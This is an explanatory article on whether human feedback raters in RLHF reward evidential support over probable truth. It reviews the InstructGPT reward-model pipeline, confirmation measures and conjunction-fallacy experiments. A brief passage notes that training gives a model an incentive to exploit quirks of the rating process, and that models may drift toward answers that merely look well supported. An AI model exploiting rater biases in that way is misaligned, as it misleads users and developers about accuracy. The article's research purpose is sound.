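# Do Human Feedback Raters Reward Evidential Support When Asked to Judge Probable Truth?

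## What are raters asked to judge, and how does support differ from probability?

Human feedback raters score or compare the answers that AI systems give. Developers pay them, usually as contractors, and use their judgments to train chatbots and other language models, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge accuracy, among other things. They often cannot be certain whether an answer is right, so even a careful rater can only estimate how probable it is.

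Research on human reasoning gives some grounds to doubt that people report probability when a question asks for it. In a long line of experiments, participants had to say which of several statements was most probable, and many seem to have judged how strongly the evidence they were given supported each one. Support and probability usually rise and fall together, so it is easy to miss when people confuse them, but the better-supported statement is sometimes the less probable one. In those cases, a model trained on ratings that confuse the two would drift away from answers that are likely to be true and towards answers that look well supported. Most of the evidence on whether raters of AI answers make this mistake is indirect.

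### How ratings become a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) clearly describes each step of the procedure for InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote sample answers to prompts (the questions and requests that users type), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then rated answers to about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, ticked boxes for particular faults, and ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

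The developers then trained a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, fitted so that the difference between two answers' scores tracks the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the last step, the answering model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the answering model so that its answers would score higher. A penalty kept the answering model from straying too far from where it had started. No person rated anything in this step. The reward model already reflected what the raters had rewarded, and the answering model was trained to produce more of it.

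Individual ratings are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and that the reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data about 70% of the time. Random disagreements tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, so they are less of a concern than a tendency that most raters share. The reward model will learn a shared tendency as readily as a real preference for true answers.

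In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which describes an early version of the method, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had the same pool of raters supply the training judgments and evaluate the finished model, an arrangement they called "perilous". A good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the developers care about. Training also gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks of the rating process.

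### What the instructions ask for

Rating instructions rarely ask for truth alone. The InstructGPT raters had to weigh whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Their guidelines for the final evaluation defined "truthful" to mean that "the output contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user", and put truth and harmlessness first for most tasks. Even then, raters were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful if the stakes were low. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier told raters to put helpfulness first when comparing answers to train the reward model, so the scores that shaped InstructGPT were judgments of helpfulness in which truth was one factor.

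Later guidelines often give correctness its own heading, which comes closer to asking raters about truth. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which accompany a dataset of ratings and preferences, raters should score factually correct answers higher and search the internet when unsure. But the guidelines also include the rule that "Misleading or incomplete answers are considered less correct than complete answers". Completeness is a sensible goal, but it tends to make an answer less probable, because each claim added for completeness could be wrong.

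*Judging the Judges* (2024) compared AI judges with human graders. Under its grading rules, if the reference answer is "December 20", a grader must mark "December" incorrect for being too vague, even though "December" is more likely to be true because it covers thirty other days as well. An answer that includes more than the question asked for, such as "December 20, in Paris", counts as correct unless the extra information is wrong, so the addition can only hurt the grade. Medical raters in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) followed a similar principle: "Even a single incorrect statement can make an otherwise accurate response inaccurate."

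None of these instructions requires a percentage, but raters still have to judge probability because their knowledge and time are limited. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a task in which raters looked for errors in two answers to the same prompt, using Wikipedia or Google to check the facts, and then gave each answer an overall quality score. They were paid £0.60 per pair, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, so that rater spent less than three minutes on both answers, including searches. With so little time, a rater will settle some facts and guess at others. When raters guess, they best serve the stated purpose by scoring an answer according to how likely it is to be correct.

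### Two things that evidence can do for a claim

The probability of a claim *h*, written P(h|e), is how likely the claim is to be true given all the evidence *e*. For a rater, *h* might be "this answer is correct", and *e* includes the question, the answer, the rater's own knowledge and any search results.

Support is how much the evidence changes the probability of a claim, from P(h) before the evidence to P(h|e) after it. Philosophers call it confirmation, and psychologists also call it impact. The evidence supports the claim if P(h|e) is higher than P(h) and counts against it if P(h|e) is lower. If the two are equal, the support is zero, however probable the claim is.

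Vincenzo Crupi, a philosopher who writes on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a test for a very rare disease. Because the disease is so rare, a patient who tests positive may still be more likely to be healthy than ill. Yet the result supports the claim that the patient is ill and counts against the more probable claim that the patient is healthy. The word "confirmed" adds to the confusion because philosophers have used it for both a high final probability and a rise in probability. Crupi quotes Wesley Salmon's remark that the distinction is "extremely fundamental" but "sometimes unnoticed".

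How much support a piece of evidence gives depends on how one measures the change. Three measures come up again and again:

- The difference is P(h|e) − P(h), the number of percentage points gained or lost.
- The log likelihood ratio is log[P(e|h) / P(e|not h)]. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false.
- The Z measure, for positive support, is the difference divided by 1 − P(h). It gives the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence has removed. For negative support the divisor is P(h) instead.

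An example illustrates all three. In *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Katya Tentori, a psychologist at the University of Trento, describes a person, O., who has a degree in violin performance. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 2% of people give music lessons but 40% of people with violin degrees do, and that 90% of people own an umbrella, violinists included. Learning of O.'s degree should then raise the probability that O. gives music lessons from 2% to 40% and leave the probability that O. owns an umbrella at 90%.

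"Gives music lessons" has a great deal of support, at 38 percentage points on the difference measure and 0.39 on Z. The likelihood ratio is about 33, so a violin degree is about 33 times as common among people who give lessons as among people who do not. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.5. "Owns an umbrella" has no support on any measure, but it is the better bet because its probability is 90%, compared with 40% for "gives music lessons."

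The measures agree on whether support is positive, negative or nil, but they can differ on which of two claims has more support. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) illustrates this with a constructed set of four claims. A claim whose probability rises from 15% to 48% ranks first on the difference measure, one that rises from 2% to 32% ranks first on the likelihood ratio, and one that rises from 70% to 98% ranks first on Z.

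They proposed Z so that conclusive proof would always count for more than inconclusive evidence. The difference measure does not meet this requirement, because proof of a claim that already stood at 90% can add only ten points, while inconclusive evidence can add forty to a claim that started at 10%. The likelihood ratio and Z both meet it. Each of the three measures still has defenders, and some philosophers hold that they capture distinct and complementary notions of support. According to Tentori, the log likelihood ratio is one of the two measures that best match people's intuitive judgments of impact.

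### What an added detail does to each

If 1% of people are expert mountaineers, and being one is independent of having a violin degree, giving music lessons and owning umbrellas, then learning of O.'s degree leaves the probability that O. is an expert mountaineer at 1%. But it raises the probability that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons from 0.02% (1% of 2%) to 0.4% (1% of 40%).

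| Claim about O. | Probability before | Probability after | Difference (percentage points) | Log likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives music lessons | 2% | 40% | 38 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Owns an umbrella | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert mountaineer | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountaineer and gives lessons | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.38 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| Mountaineer and owns an umbrella | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

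The pair "mountaineer and gives lessons" has become twenty times as probable as it was, so it has gained support. "Mountaineer" on its own has gained none. But at 0.4% the pair remains less probable than "mountaineer" alone at 1%, and less probable than "mountaineer and owns an umbrella" at 0.9%. (The measures differ wildly on how impressive the gain is. On the log likelihood ratio the pair has nearly as much support as "gives music lessons"; on the other two it has about a hundredth as much.)

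No choice of numbers could have put the pair above "mountaineer". Everyone who climbs mountains and gives lessons climbs mountains, so the pair cannot be true more often than its first part. This is the conjunction rule:

P(h₁ and h₂ | e) ≤ P(h₁ | e)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. In *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013), 83% of the fallacious choices in the violinist scenario were for the music lessons and the rest were for the umbrella.

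This rule does not hold for support. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, worked out general conditions under which a conjunction gains more support than one of its parts. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, restate them compactly. If the evidence gives no support to h₁, or counts against it, but supports h₂ when h₁ is taken as given, then the evidence supports "h₁ and h₂" more than it supports h₁. The result holds on six measures of support, including the three above.

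With the difference measure, this happens because the probability of h₁ is the probability of "h₁ with h₂" plus the probability of "h₁ without h₂", both before and after the evidence arrives. The change in the conjunction's probability therefore exceeds the change in h₁'s by exactly the probability that "h₁ without h₂" loses. Under the two conditions, "h₁ without h₂" must become less probable, because h₁ has become no more probable and a larger share of it now comes with h₂. In the example, "mountaineer who gives no lessons" falls from 0.98% to 0.6%, a drop of 0.38 points, which is the support that the pair gained.

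The conditions fit the best-known case in the literature. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman, Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and most of their participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy* (Trpin and Hartmann, 2024) presents the argument that the description lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller, or leaves it about the same, and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. The 2008 account also describes the two parts of the conjunction as at most mildly at odds with each other, which is presumably why *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) counts three conditions when it restates the account. The ranking is still an error on this account, which holds that people assess support soundly and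 then give it as the answer to a question about probability.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, which matters for AI answers because every part of them usually has some support. Atkinson and colleagues show that a conjunction can gain more support than either of its parts when the evidence favours both. In their example, a child has measles, and they assume that measles always causes a fever and red spots. Given the measles, "fever", "spots" and "fever and spots" are all certain. But "fever and spots" was the least probable of the three beforehand, so its probability rises the most. Similarly, a detailed answer whose details all fit the question can have more support than any one of its parts, even though it is no more probable than the least probable part.

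The conjunction rule applies only when both claims are judged on the same evidence. If one rater sees only a detailed answer and another sees only a bare one, they have different evidence, and the first might reasonably take the detail as a sign that the answer comes from a knowledgeable source. A rater who sees both answers side by side judges them on the same evidence. If the longer answer makes the same claim as the shorter one and adds another, it cannot be more likely to be wholly correct.

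### Three ways to reward support

"Rewarding support" can mean different things in a rating task, depending on what counts as the evidence. For example, a user might write that a laptop runs hot and ask what is wrong with it. One answer blames a faulty memory chip. Another blames both a faulty memory chip and a fan clogged with dust. The example assumes that the heat is not evidence for or against a faulty chip.

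A rater might reward an answer for a detail that fits the question. The heat supports the claim about dust, just as the violin degree supported the claim about music lessons, so the second answer reads as the better diagnosis even though it is less likely to be entirely correct. Here the question or its context is the evidence, and it supports part of the answer. The psychology experiments on the conjunction fallacy test whether people give this kind of credit.

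Whether preferring the second answer is a mistake depends on the instruction. If raters are asked to judge overall quality, the second answer may well deserve to win, since cleaning the fan will probably help. It may also deserve to win on correctness if correctness means the share of an answer's statements that are true, because adding a likely statement to a doubtful one raises the expected share. The conjunction rule applies when the rater has to judge whether the whole answer is correct and a single false statement makes it incorrect. When guidelines leave this open, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a rater reasoned badly or read the question differently.

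A rater might instead credit a rationale, meaning text shown with the answer that argues for it or explains it. If the first answer came with a paragraph on how memory chips fail and why laptops of this age are prone to it, the answer would be the claim and the paragraph would be the evidence. Or the rater might credit a cited source, such as a link to the manufacturer's repair page. A single score can then easily conflate whether the page supports the statement with whether the statement is true. These can differ, because a mistaken page can fully support a false statement and a true statement can come with a useless link.

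The psychology experiments do not carry over directly to most studies of AI answers, which concern rationales and citations. Someone who judges a claim more probable because a fitting detail was added has broken a law of probability, and an experimenter can establish this using only the description of Linda or O. But a rater who raises a score after reading a good rationale may be updating correctly, so the higher score alone does not show an error.

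How far the score should move depends on how much more often convincing rationales accompany right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a rater gives an answer a 50% chance of being correct, and convincing rationales come with 90% of the system's correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, which turns even odds into odds of 3 to 2, so the rater should go up to 60%. A rater who goes up to 80% is right to raise the score but raises it too far. If convincing rationales were equally common for right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 and the score should not move, however good the argument sounds. A rationale with steps that the rater can check can justify a large rise if those steps hold up, because a wrong answer would be much less likely to survive the checking.

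Higher ratings for wrong answers therefore don't prove that raters reasoned badly. With the numbers above, a rater who reasons perfectly raises their estimate that an answer is correct from 50% to 60% when it has a convincing rationale, even if the answer is wrong, and lowers it to 20% when it doesn't. Detecting an error requires comparing the ratings with how often such answers are correct. In this example, 60% of answers with convincing rationales are correct, so raters who put the figure at 80% give the rationale 20 percentage points too much credit.

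## What did experiments find when they separated support from probability?

Most experiments that separate support from probability use the conjunction fallacy, because experimenters can recognise it without knowing the true probabilities.

### Why Linda and Mr. F cannot settle the matter

Tversky and Kahneman published the two best-known problems in 1983. In the Linda problem, participants were told that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she has a philosophy degree and cares about social justice, and that she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a feminist bank teller.

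In the other problem, participants read that a health survey of men of all ages and occupations in British Columbia included a Mr. F., picked at random. They judged whether it was more probable that Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks, or that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55. According to Tentori's review chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, 80–90% of participants ranked the longer statements as more probable.

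Those rates leave the cause open, because the added detail in each problem is both probable and well supported. Linda probably is a feminist, and her description also makes this more probable than it would be for a woman chosen at random. A man who has had a heart attack probably is over 55, and the heart attack makes this more probable too. (The support comes from the description in Linda's case and from the other half of the statement in Mr. F.'s.)

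So people might choose the longer statement because the added detail has a lot of support, or because the detail is probable. A probable detail could mislead them if, for instance, they average the probabilities of the two parts. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist, the average is 42.5%, well above 5%. Random slips in judgment would also cause more errors when the detail is probable, because the pair is then almost as probable as the single claim and a small slip can reverse their order.

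Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when they told participants only Linda's age. This doesn't separate support from probability either, because removing the description makes "feminist" both less probable and less supported.

### Pulling the two apart

Crupi and colleagues proposed the explanation based on support in 2008, without new experiments. Tentori, Crupi and Russo then tested it in four studies, published in 2013 as *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*. Russo's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Sulle determinanti della fallacia della congiunzione*, describes four such experiments in detail, and her counts give the same percentages that Tentori quotes from the published work. All the participants came from two Italian universities, and nearly all were students.

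In the violinist scenario, thirty participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. The first statement is the only defensible choice. Errors should favour the umbrella if people go by the probability of the added detail, and the music lessons if they go by its evidential support.

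Separate groups judged probability and support. For probability, participants imagined 100 violin graduates who are expert mountaineers and estimated either how many give music lessons or how many own an umbrella, so that one answer could not influence the other. For support, participants learned that someone is an expert mountaineer and considered the claim that this person gives music lessons. They then learned that the person has a violin degree and marked how much this weakened or strengthened the claim, on a scale from −10 to +10.

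On average, participants thought that 35 of the 100 mountaineers give lessons and 67 own an umbrella. They rated the support for lessons at 5.6 and for the umbrella at −0.1. They therefore judged owning an umbrella to be more probable than giving lessons, but less well supported.

Of the 30 people who had to choose, six picked the bare statement, 20 picked the lessons and four picked the umbrella. The overall error rate was therefore 80%, and 83% of the errors were choices of the lessons, the supported detail. The table gives both percentages for this scenario and four others.

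| Person | Added details (supported / other) | Estimated probability, out of 100 | Rated support | People who erred | Errors on the supported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin graduate and mountaineer | Gives music lessons / owns an umbrella | 35 / 67 | 5.6 / −0.1 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Swedish woman studying in Italy | Works as a model / has brown hair | 19 / 25 | 2.5 / −4.1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
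| Competitor in athletics | Is under 25 / has brown hair | 66 / 59 | 3.3 / −0.2 | 23 of 40 (58%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |
| Surgeon | Is male / is right-handed | 77 / 78 | 2.4 / 0.2 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Swiss person | Can ski / has a driving licence | 76 / 75 | 3.1 / −0.3 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the errors, not of all participants. In the Swiss scenario, 15 of the 40 participants (38%) chose the skier, which accounted for 79% of the errors. Slightly more than half of the participants answered correctly.

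Like the Mr. F. scenario, the athletics, surgeon and Swiss scenarios give no background, and one half of the statement supports the other. They are a weaker test than the violinist scenario. Tentori's chapter describes skiing as the less probable detail for a Swiss person, but in Russo's figures the two details are almost equally probable. If probability drove the errors, they should have split about evenly in the Swiss scenario and gone mostly to the umbrella in the violinist scenario, but neither happened.

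Russo also tested two scenarios besides the violinist and the Swedish student, in which 77% and 86% of the errors involved the supported detail. But for these two, her appendix lists different details for the choice task than for the measurements, so they are less reliable evidence that she had separated support from probability.

An earlier experiment in the thesis used a simpler contrast. Participants read that J. is an American man and chose between "speaks fluent Italian", "speaks fluent Italian and is obese" and "speaks fluent Italian and is not obese". Of 59 people, 47 erred by choosing one of the two longer statements, and 36 of them chose "obese". In a separate group, only 47% thought that such a man was more likely to be obese than not, but 88% of a third group said that being American strengthened the claim that he is obese. Russo points out that people process negative statements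 less easily, which might have made some avoid "not obese". The violinist experiment avoided this problem by using only positive details.

These experiments all compare group averages, so someone who chose the music lessons might have been one of the few who thought lessons more common than umbrellas. In the last experiment, Russo therefore had the same 63 people make the choices, estimate the probabilities and rate the support. They erred in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the scenario, and made 91 errors in all. Of these, 49 fitted only the person's support ratings, 22 fitted only their probability estimates, and 20 fitted both.

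Support still has a stronger effect than probability, but by roughly two to one, compared with four or five to one in the violinist scenario. In about a quarter of the errors, people went against their own view of what the evidence supported, so support is at best the main cause of the fallacy, not the only one. Even the claim that it is the main cause has been challenged, starting with the three experiments in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*.

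### How well people judge support

The explanation assumes that people judge support well, and separate evidence shows that they do. In 2007, Tentori and others compared people's ratings of support with the formal measures, using urns of coloured balls so that they could calculate exactly how much each draw should change the probability of a claim. People's ratings were accurate, and the study is part of the evidence that the log likelihood ratio matches intuition well. Russo adds that the final probability of a claim predicted the ratings poorly, so people asked about support do not simply report probability.

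No formula fully captures these ratings. Every proposed measure of support is calculated from probabilities alone, but Tentori, Crupi and Osherson found in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation* that people's ratings also depend on other things. This doesn't undermine the violinist result, because the participants rated support directly, so the experimenters didn't need a formula to tell which detail had more support.

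Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, compared judgments of probability with judgments of evidential support on material with known answers. They first surveyed 200 undergraduates at University College London, half women and half men, asking dozens of questions, such as whether they had a driving licence, liked cigars or supported a football team. The replies gave the true probability that a male or female student at the university had each characteristic, and showed how much learning a student's sex should change the probability of that characteristic.

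The researchers then chose 28 characteristics and paired each with "X is a male student" and "X is a female student", which made 56 arguments. They balanced the set so that high and low probabilities were equally common and each occurred equally often with positive, neutral and negative support. This removed the usual correlation between probability and support.

New participants from the same university judged both the probability and the support for all 56 arguments, then judged them again seven to ten days later. Their judgments of support were closer to the true values than their judgments of probability, and changed less between the two sessions. The support judgments also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments. For example, if 50% of students had a licence and 60% of the men did (invented figures), being male would support having a licence, and an error of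 this kind would be an estimate above 60% for the men.

This study extends the case beyond the conjunction fallacy, since the participants judged single claims. But a mistaken belief could also explain the link between support judgments and probability errors. Someone who wrongly believes that nearly all male students follow football will overrate both the probability and the support, without either judgment influencing the other.

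A similar effect may occur with simple shapes. In *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, Pighin, Tentori and Mangiarulo (2022) briefly showed people sets of figures that varied in shape and colour. They then drew one figure, revealed one feature, such as its shape, and asked people to predict the other. Suppose a set contains two black circles, two white circles and two white triangles. A circle is equally likely to be black or white, but learning that the figure is a circle raises the probability of black from a third to a half. Across three experiments, people's probability judgments were systematically distorted, which Pighin and colleagues connect to this kind of support.

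### Did participants misunderstand the question?

Critics have long suspected that participants in conjunction experiments reason correctly but answer a different question from the one intended. If so, the high error rates would be due to badly worded problems. Researchers have tested three ways participants might have misunderstood the question.

People might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism and this one doesn't. Experimenters have tried rewording the statement as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". A stronger remedy is to add "a bank teller and not active in the feminist movement" as a separate option, because it would be odd to list the same option twice. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) tested this remedy in *The conjunction fallacy*. According to Tentori's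 chapter, errors became less common than in the original problems, but most people still made them. Russo's question about the American man also included such an option, "speaks fluent Italian and is not obese", and 80% of her participants still erred.

The word "probable" is also ambiguous. Dictionaries allow it to mean plausible or believable, and a feminist bank teller may well be a more believable character than a plain one. Bets avoid this ambiguity, because anyone who wants to win should back the statement most likely to be true. The blog post *Debating the conjunction fallacy* cites a version of the Linda problem in which 60 students said which statement they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% still chose the conjunction. When other experimenters had people bet real money on future events, errors also fell, but most participants still made them.

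People may also misread the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and someone who read the Linda statement that way would not be wrong to rank it above "Linda is a bank teller". The same is true of someone who thought the question was how probable it is that Linda is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller. In one betting experiment, the instructions reminded participants that "both events must happen for you to win the money on this bet". Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used Venn diagrams to check how people understood the word. The fallacy remained common in both cases, and it also persisted after training in recognising the different meanings of "and".

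Tentori concludes that misunderstanding somewhat inflated the original rates, but that a carefully worded problem with suitable content can still mislead more than half of respondents.

In 2002, Sides and colleagues suggested that people misread the question by taking "probability" to mean support. Russo rejects this and argues that people understand the question but let support guide their answer. Explaining what "probable" means in rating guidelines should largely solve the problem if Sides and colleagues are right, but it might help very little if Russo is. The betting results fit Russo's explanation better, because a bet gives people a reason to care about the probability itself, and most still chose wrongly.

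### Physicians make the same error

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists about a 55-year-old woman with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Most thought she was more likely to have both shortness of breath and weakness on one side of her body than to have the weakness at all. The question has the same structure as the Linda problem, because shortness of breath is a typical symptom of an embolism and one-sided weakness is not. When the researchers showed physicians their mistakes, they did not defend them. Most seemed "surprised and dismayed to have made an elementary error of reasoning", which suggests that they had not merely read the question differently.

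In *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment*, Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018) found a more extreme version of the error in both diagnosis and prognosis. A significant number of physicians judged a pair of claims more probable than either claim by itself. Averaging alone cannot explain this, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. Support can explain it, because evidence that favours both claims may favour the pair even more, as measles does for fever and spots. The researchers concluded that the physicians' judgments followed how strongly clinical signs and diagnoses support each other.

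A learning experiment by Lagnado and Shanks (2002), which Russo describes, produced a related error without using the word "and". Participants learned which symptoms went with which diagnoses, some of which were special cases of others, as "Chinese flu" is of "flu". The researchers arranged the symptoms to support the specific diagnosis more strongly, and participants judged it more probable than the general one, although everyone with Chinese flu has flu. An AI answer can likewise be more specific than a rival without containing an extra sentence.

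### How these tasks differ from rating an AI answer

None of these participants rated AI answers, and the experiments leave out much of what raters do. Most obviously, raters can often check a claim, such as the date of a treaty, whereas participants could not look up whether O. gives music lessons. Once a rater has confirmed every claim in an answer, the rater is no longer uncertain, so support cannot distort the judgment. If the error carries over to raters, it should mostly affect claims they cannot check or do not have time to check.

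The options in the experiments also differ by exactly one detail, which makes the mistake provable. Two AI answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, including length, tone and main claim. A rater may have good reasons to prefer the more detailed answer, and the choice alone would not show whether support played a part.

The source of the detail also matters. Participants can't learn anything about O. from an experimenter's decision to include the statement about the umbrella, but a rater who sees a single AI answer can reasonably treat its detail as a sign that the source is knowledgeable.

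Error rates also depend on how people give their answers. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, collect figures from earlier studies of problems like Linda's. The share of people who committed the fallacy was 87% when they ranked the statements, 70% when they rated each statement from 0 to 100, and 22% when they estimated how many of 100 such people would fit each statement. These figures come from different studies, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to the effect of format. Raters of AI answers mostly rank answers or score them on a scale, which resembles the formats with high error rates, though a score for overall quality is not an estimate of probability.

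Error rates also depend on a problem's content. Marshall and Meins also describe a game in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, while a two-person team wins only if both members draw one. Participants knew how many blue chips each bag held. When the single player's chances were good, 9% wrongly backed the team, and when they were poor, 29% did. Nothing in the game supports one draw over another, so support can't explain these errors, but they are much rarer than errors about people like Linda.

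The high rates therefore come from problems that researchers designed to produce errors. Tentori notes that only some conjunctions mislead people, typically those where the added detail is both probable and well supported. Raters may see few or many such cases in their ordinary work. But language models generally write details that fit the question, much as Tversky and Kahneman added a fitting detail to "bank teller".

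## Could something other than support explain those findings?

In the violinist experiment, most people who erred chose "gives music lessons" over "owns an umbrella", although participants thought owning an umbrella was more probable. The two details differ in more than support. Giving music lessons is a more natural thing to mention about a violinist than owning an umbrella. We also learn more about someone from hearing that they give music lessons, since most people own an umbrella. Critics have based rival explanations on differences like these.

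If a rival explanation is right, raters of AI answers might still overrate detailed answers, but not the same ones they would overrate if they judged by support. For example, a rater who judges by support would give no credit for a probable detail that the evidence has no bearing on, while a rater who judges by relevance would credit that detail whenever the user had asked about it.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is close to the support account. They proposed that people judge how well a statement represents the evidence, and "feminist bank teller" represents Linda's description better than "bank teller" does. Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer objected that this was too vague to predict when people would err. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths made the explanation precise by measuring representativeness with the log likelihood ratio, which is also a measure of support. In *What Can the Conjunction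 Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Tentori therefore treats the support account as a more exact and general version of Tversky and Kahneman's explanation.

### Do the support conditions predict the fallacy?

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested the three conditions of the 2008 support account: no support for the first claim, support for the added detail, and at most a mild conflict between the two. In *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, he concludes that these conditions are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the fallacy.

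In his first experiment, people still tended to commit the fallacy in cases that did not meet all three conditions, though the conditions seemed to have some causal link to it. In his other two experiments, people did not tend to commit the fallacy in some cases that met all three. He concluded that the conditions have at best a weak influence on it, and that other accounts based on support face the same problem.

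Tentori and Crupi replied that the results do not undermine their account, properly understood, and collected new data to defend it. The first experiment is the easier one to answer because, as the measles example showed, a pair can have more support than its parts even when the conditions fail. Errors in such cases are therefore a problem for the support account only if the pair did not have more support than its parts.

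The other two experiments are harder to dismiss. How much they count against the account depends largely on what an explanation of the fallacy has to achieve. If support has to mislead most people whenever it is present, the account is false, and the Swiss scenario from the 2013 studies alone would refute it, because slightly more than half of the participants answered correctly. If support only has to make errors more likely, the account is compatible with cases where most people answer correctly. But it then needs something else to explain why support misleads people in some problems and hardly at all in others, because the three conditions don't explain that difference.

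A related error seems to lie outside the account. People judge "All sofas have backrests" more likely to be true than "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". But the extra words can't make the statement less likely to be true, because if all sofas have backrests, the uncomfortable handmade ones do too. The problem contains no evidence that could support either statement. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes several repairs that Jönsson and Assarsson (2016) tried without success. They treated the absence of evidence as a kind of evidence, which gives both statements zero support. They also let people search their own knowledge for evidence, supposed that the statements support some unstated hypothesis, and let each statement support the other.

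The sofa problem shows that people can get the order of two probabilities wrong even without any evidence to distract them. Support may still play a part in Linda's case, since two similar errors can have different causes.

### Does more support lead to more errors?

Fisk and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether people who see more support for a detail commit the fallacy more often. The 2013 studies had instead compared supported details with unsupported ones.

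Eighty students and staff at a university in north-west England read five scenarios, each with two claims. Three scenarios described a person (the violinist, Linda, and Bill, who may be an accountant and may play jazz). The other two, about an athlete and a heart-attack patient, had no description, so one claim served as evidence for the other. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 100 how probable each claim was on its own and how probable both were together. They then marked on a scale how far the evidence strengthened or weakened the claims.

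Between 33% and 44% of participants committed the fallacy, depending on the scenario. The results on support are mixed:

- In the three scenarios with a description, support ratings for the added detail did not significantly predict who would err (p = 0.12 in the fuller of two analyses).
- In the same three scenarios, people erred more often when they thought that the description counted against the other claim, such as Bill's playing jazz. The support account predicts this.
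- In the two scenarios without a description, higher support ratings did go with more errors in the fuller analysis (p = 0.03). Fisk and colleagues describe this result in the body of the paper, but their abstract mentions only the absence of a significant link.
- In none of the scenarios did support for the detail significantly predict how probable people thought the pair was.

The last result matters most for the mechanism. Fisk and colleagues conclude that their data rule out the obvious one, in which support raises the judged probability of the pair above that of the single claim. Unexpectedly, they found that people who saw strong support for the added detail gave *lower* estimates for the other claim. For example, someone who thought that the violin degree strongly supported "gives music lessons" tended to think "expert mountaineer" less probable. This could also produce the fallacy,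 by lowering the judged probability of the single claim. If raters behave like this, they would underrate the bare answer instead of overrating the detailed one, but they would still rate the detailed one higher.

Fisk and colleagues also checked each person's answers separately. Of the 41 participants who saw at least one detail as unsupported, 22% erred more often as support rose or once it passed some threshold, which is exactly the share expected if support made no difference.

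The experiment could not have replicated the 2013 result because it had no unsupported details. Fisk's team chose all five added details to have support, and participants agreed that they did. No participant faced a choice like the one between the music lessons and the umbrella. If it matters mainly whether a detail has support, not how much, comparing strong support with somewhat weaker support would reveal little. In the scenarios with descriptions, participants also judged the added details probable (67% to 70% on average), so the materials did not separate support from probability.

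The studies also differed in format. In the 2013 study, people saw three statements together and had to pick one. Fisk's participants gave each statement a number, which usually produces fewer errors. The analysis relied on differences between people in how they marked a support scale. Some people mark near the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, whatever they think of the evidence, and this obscures any real relationship.

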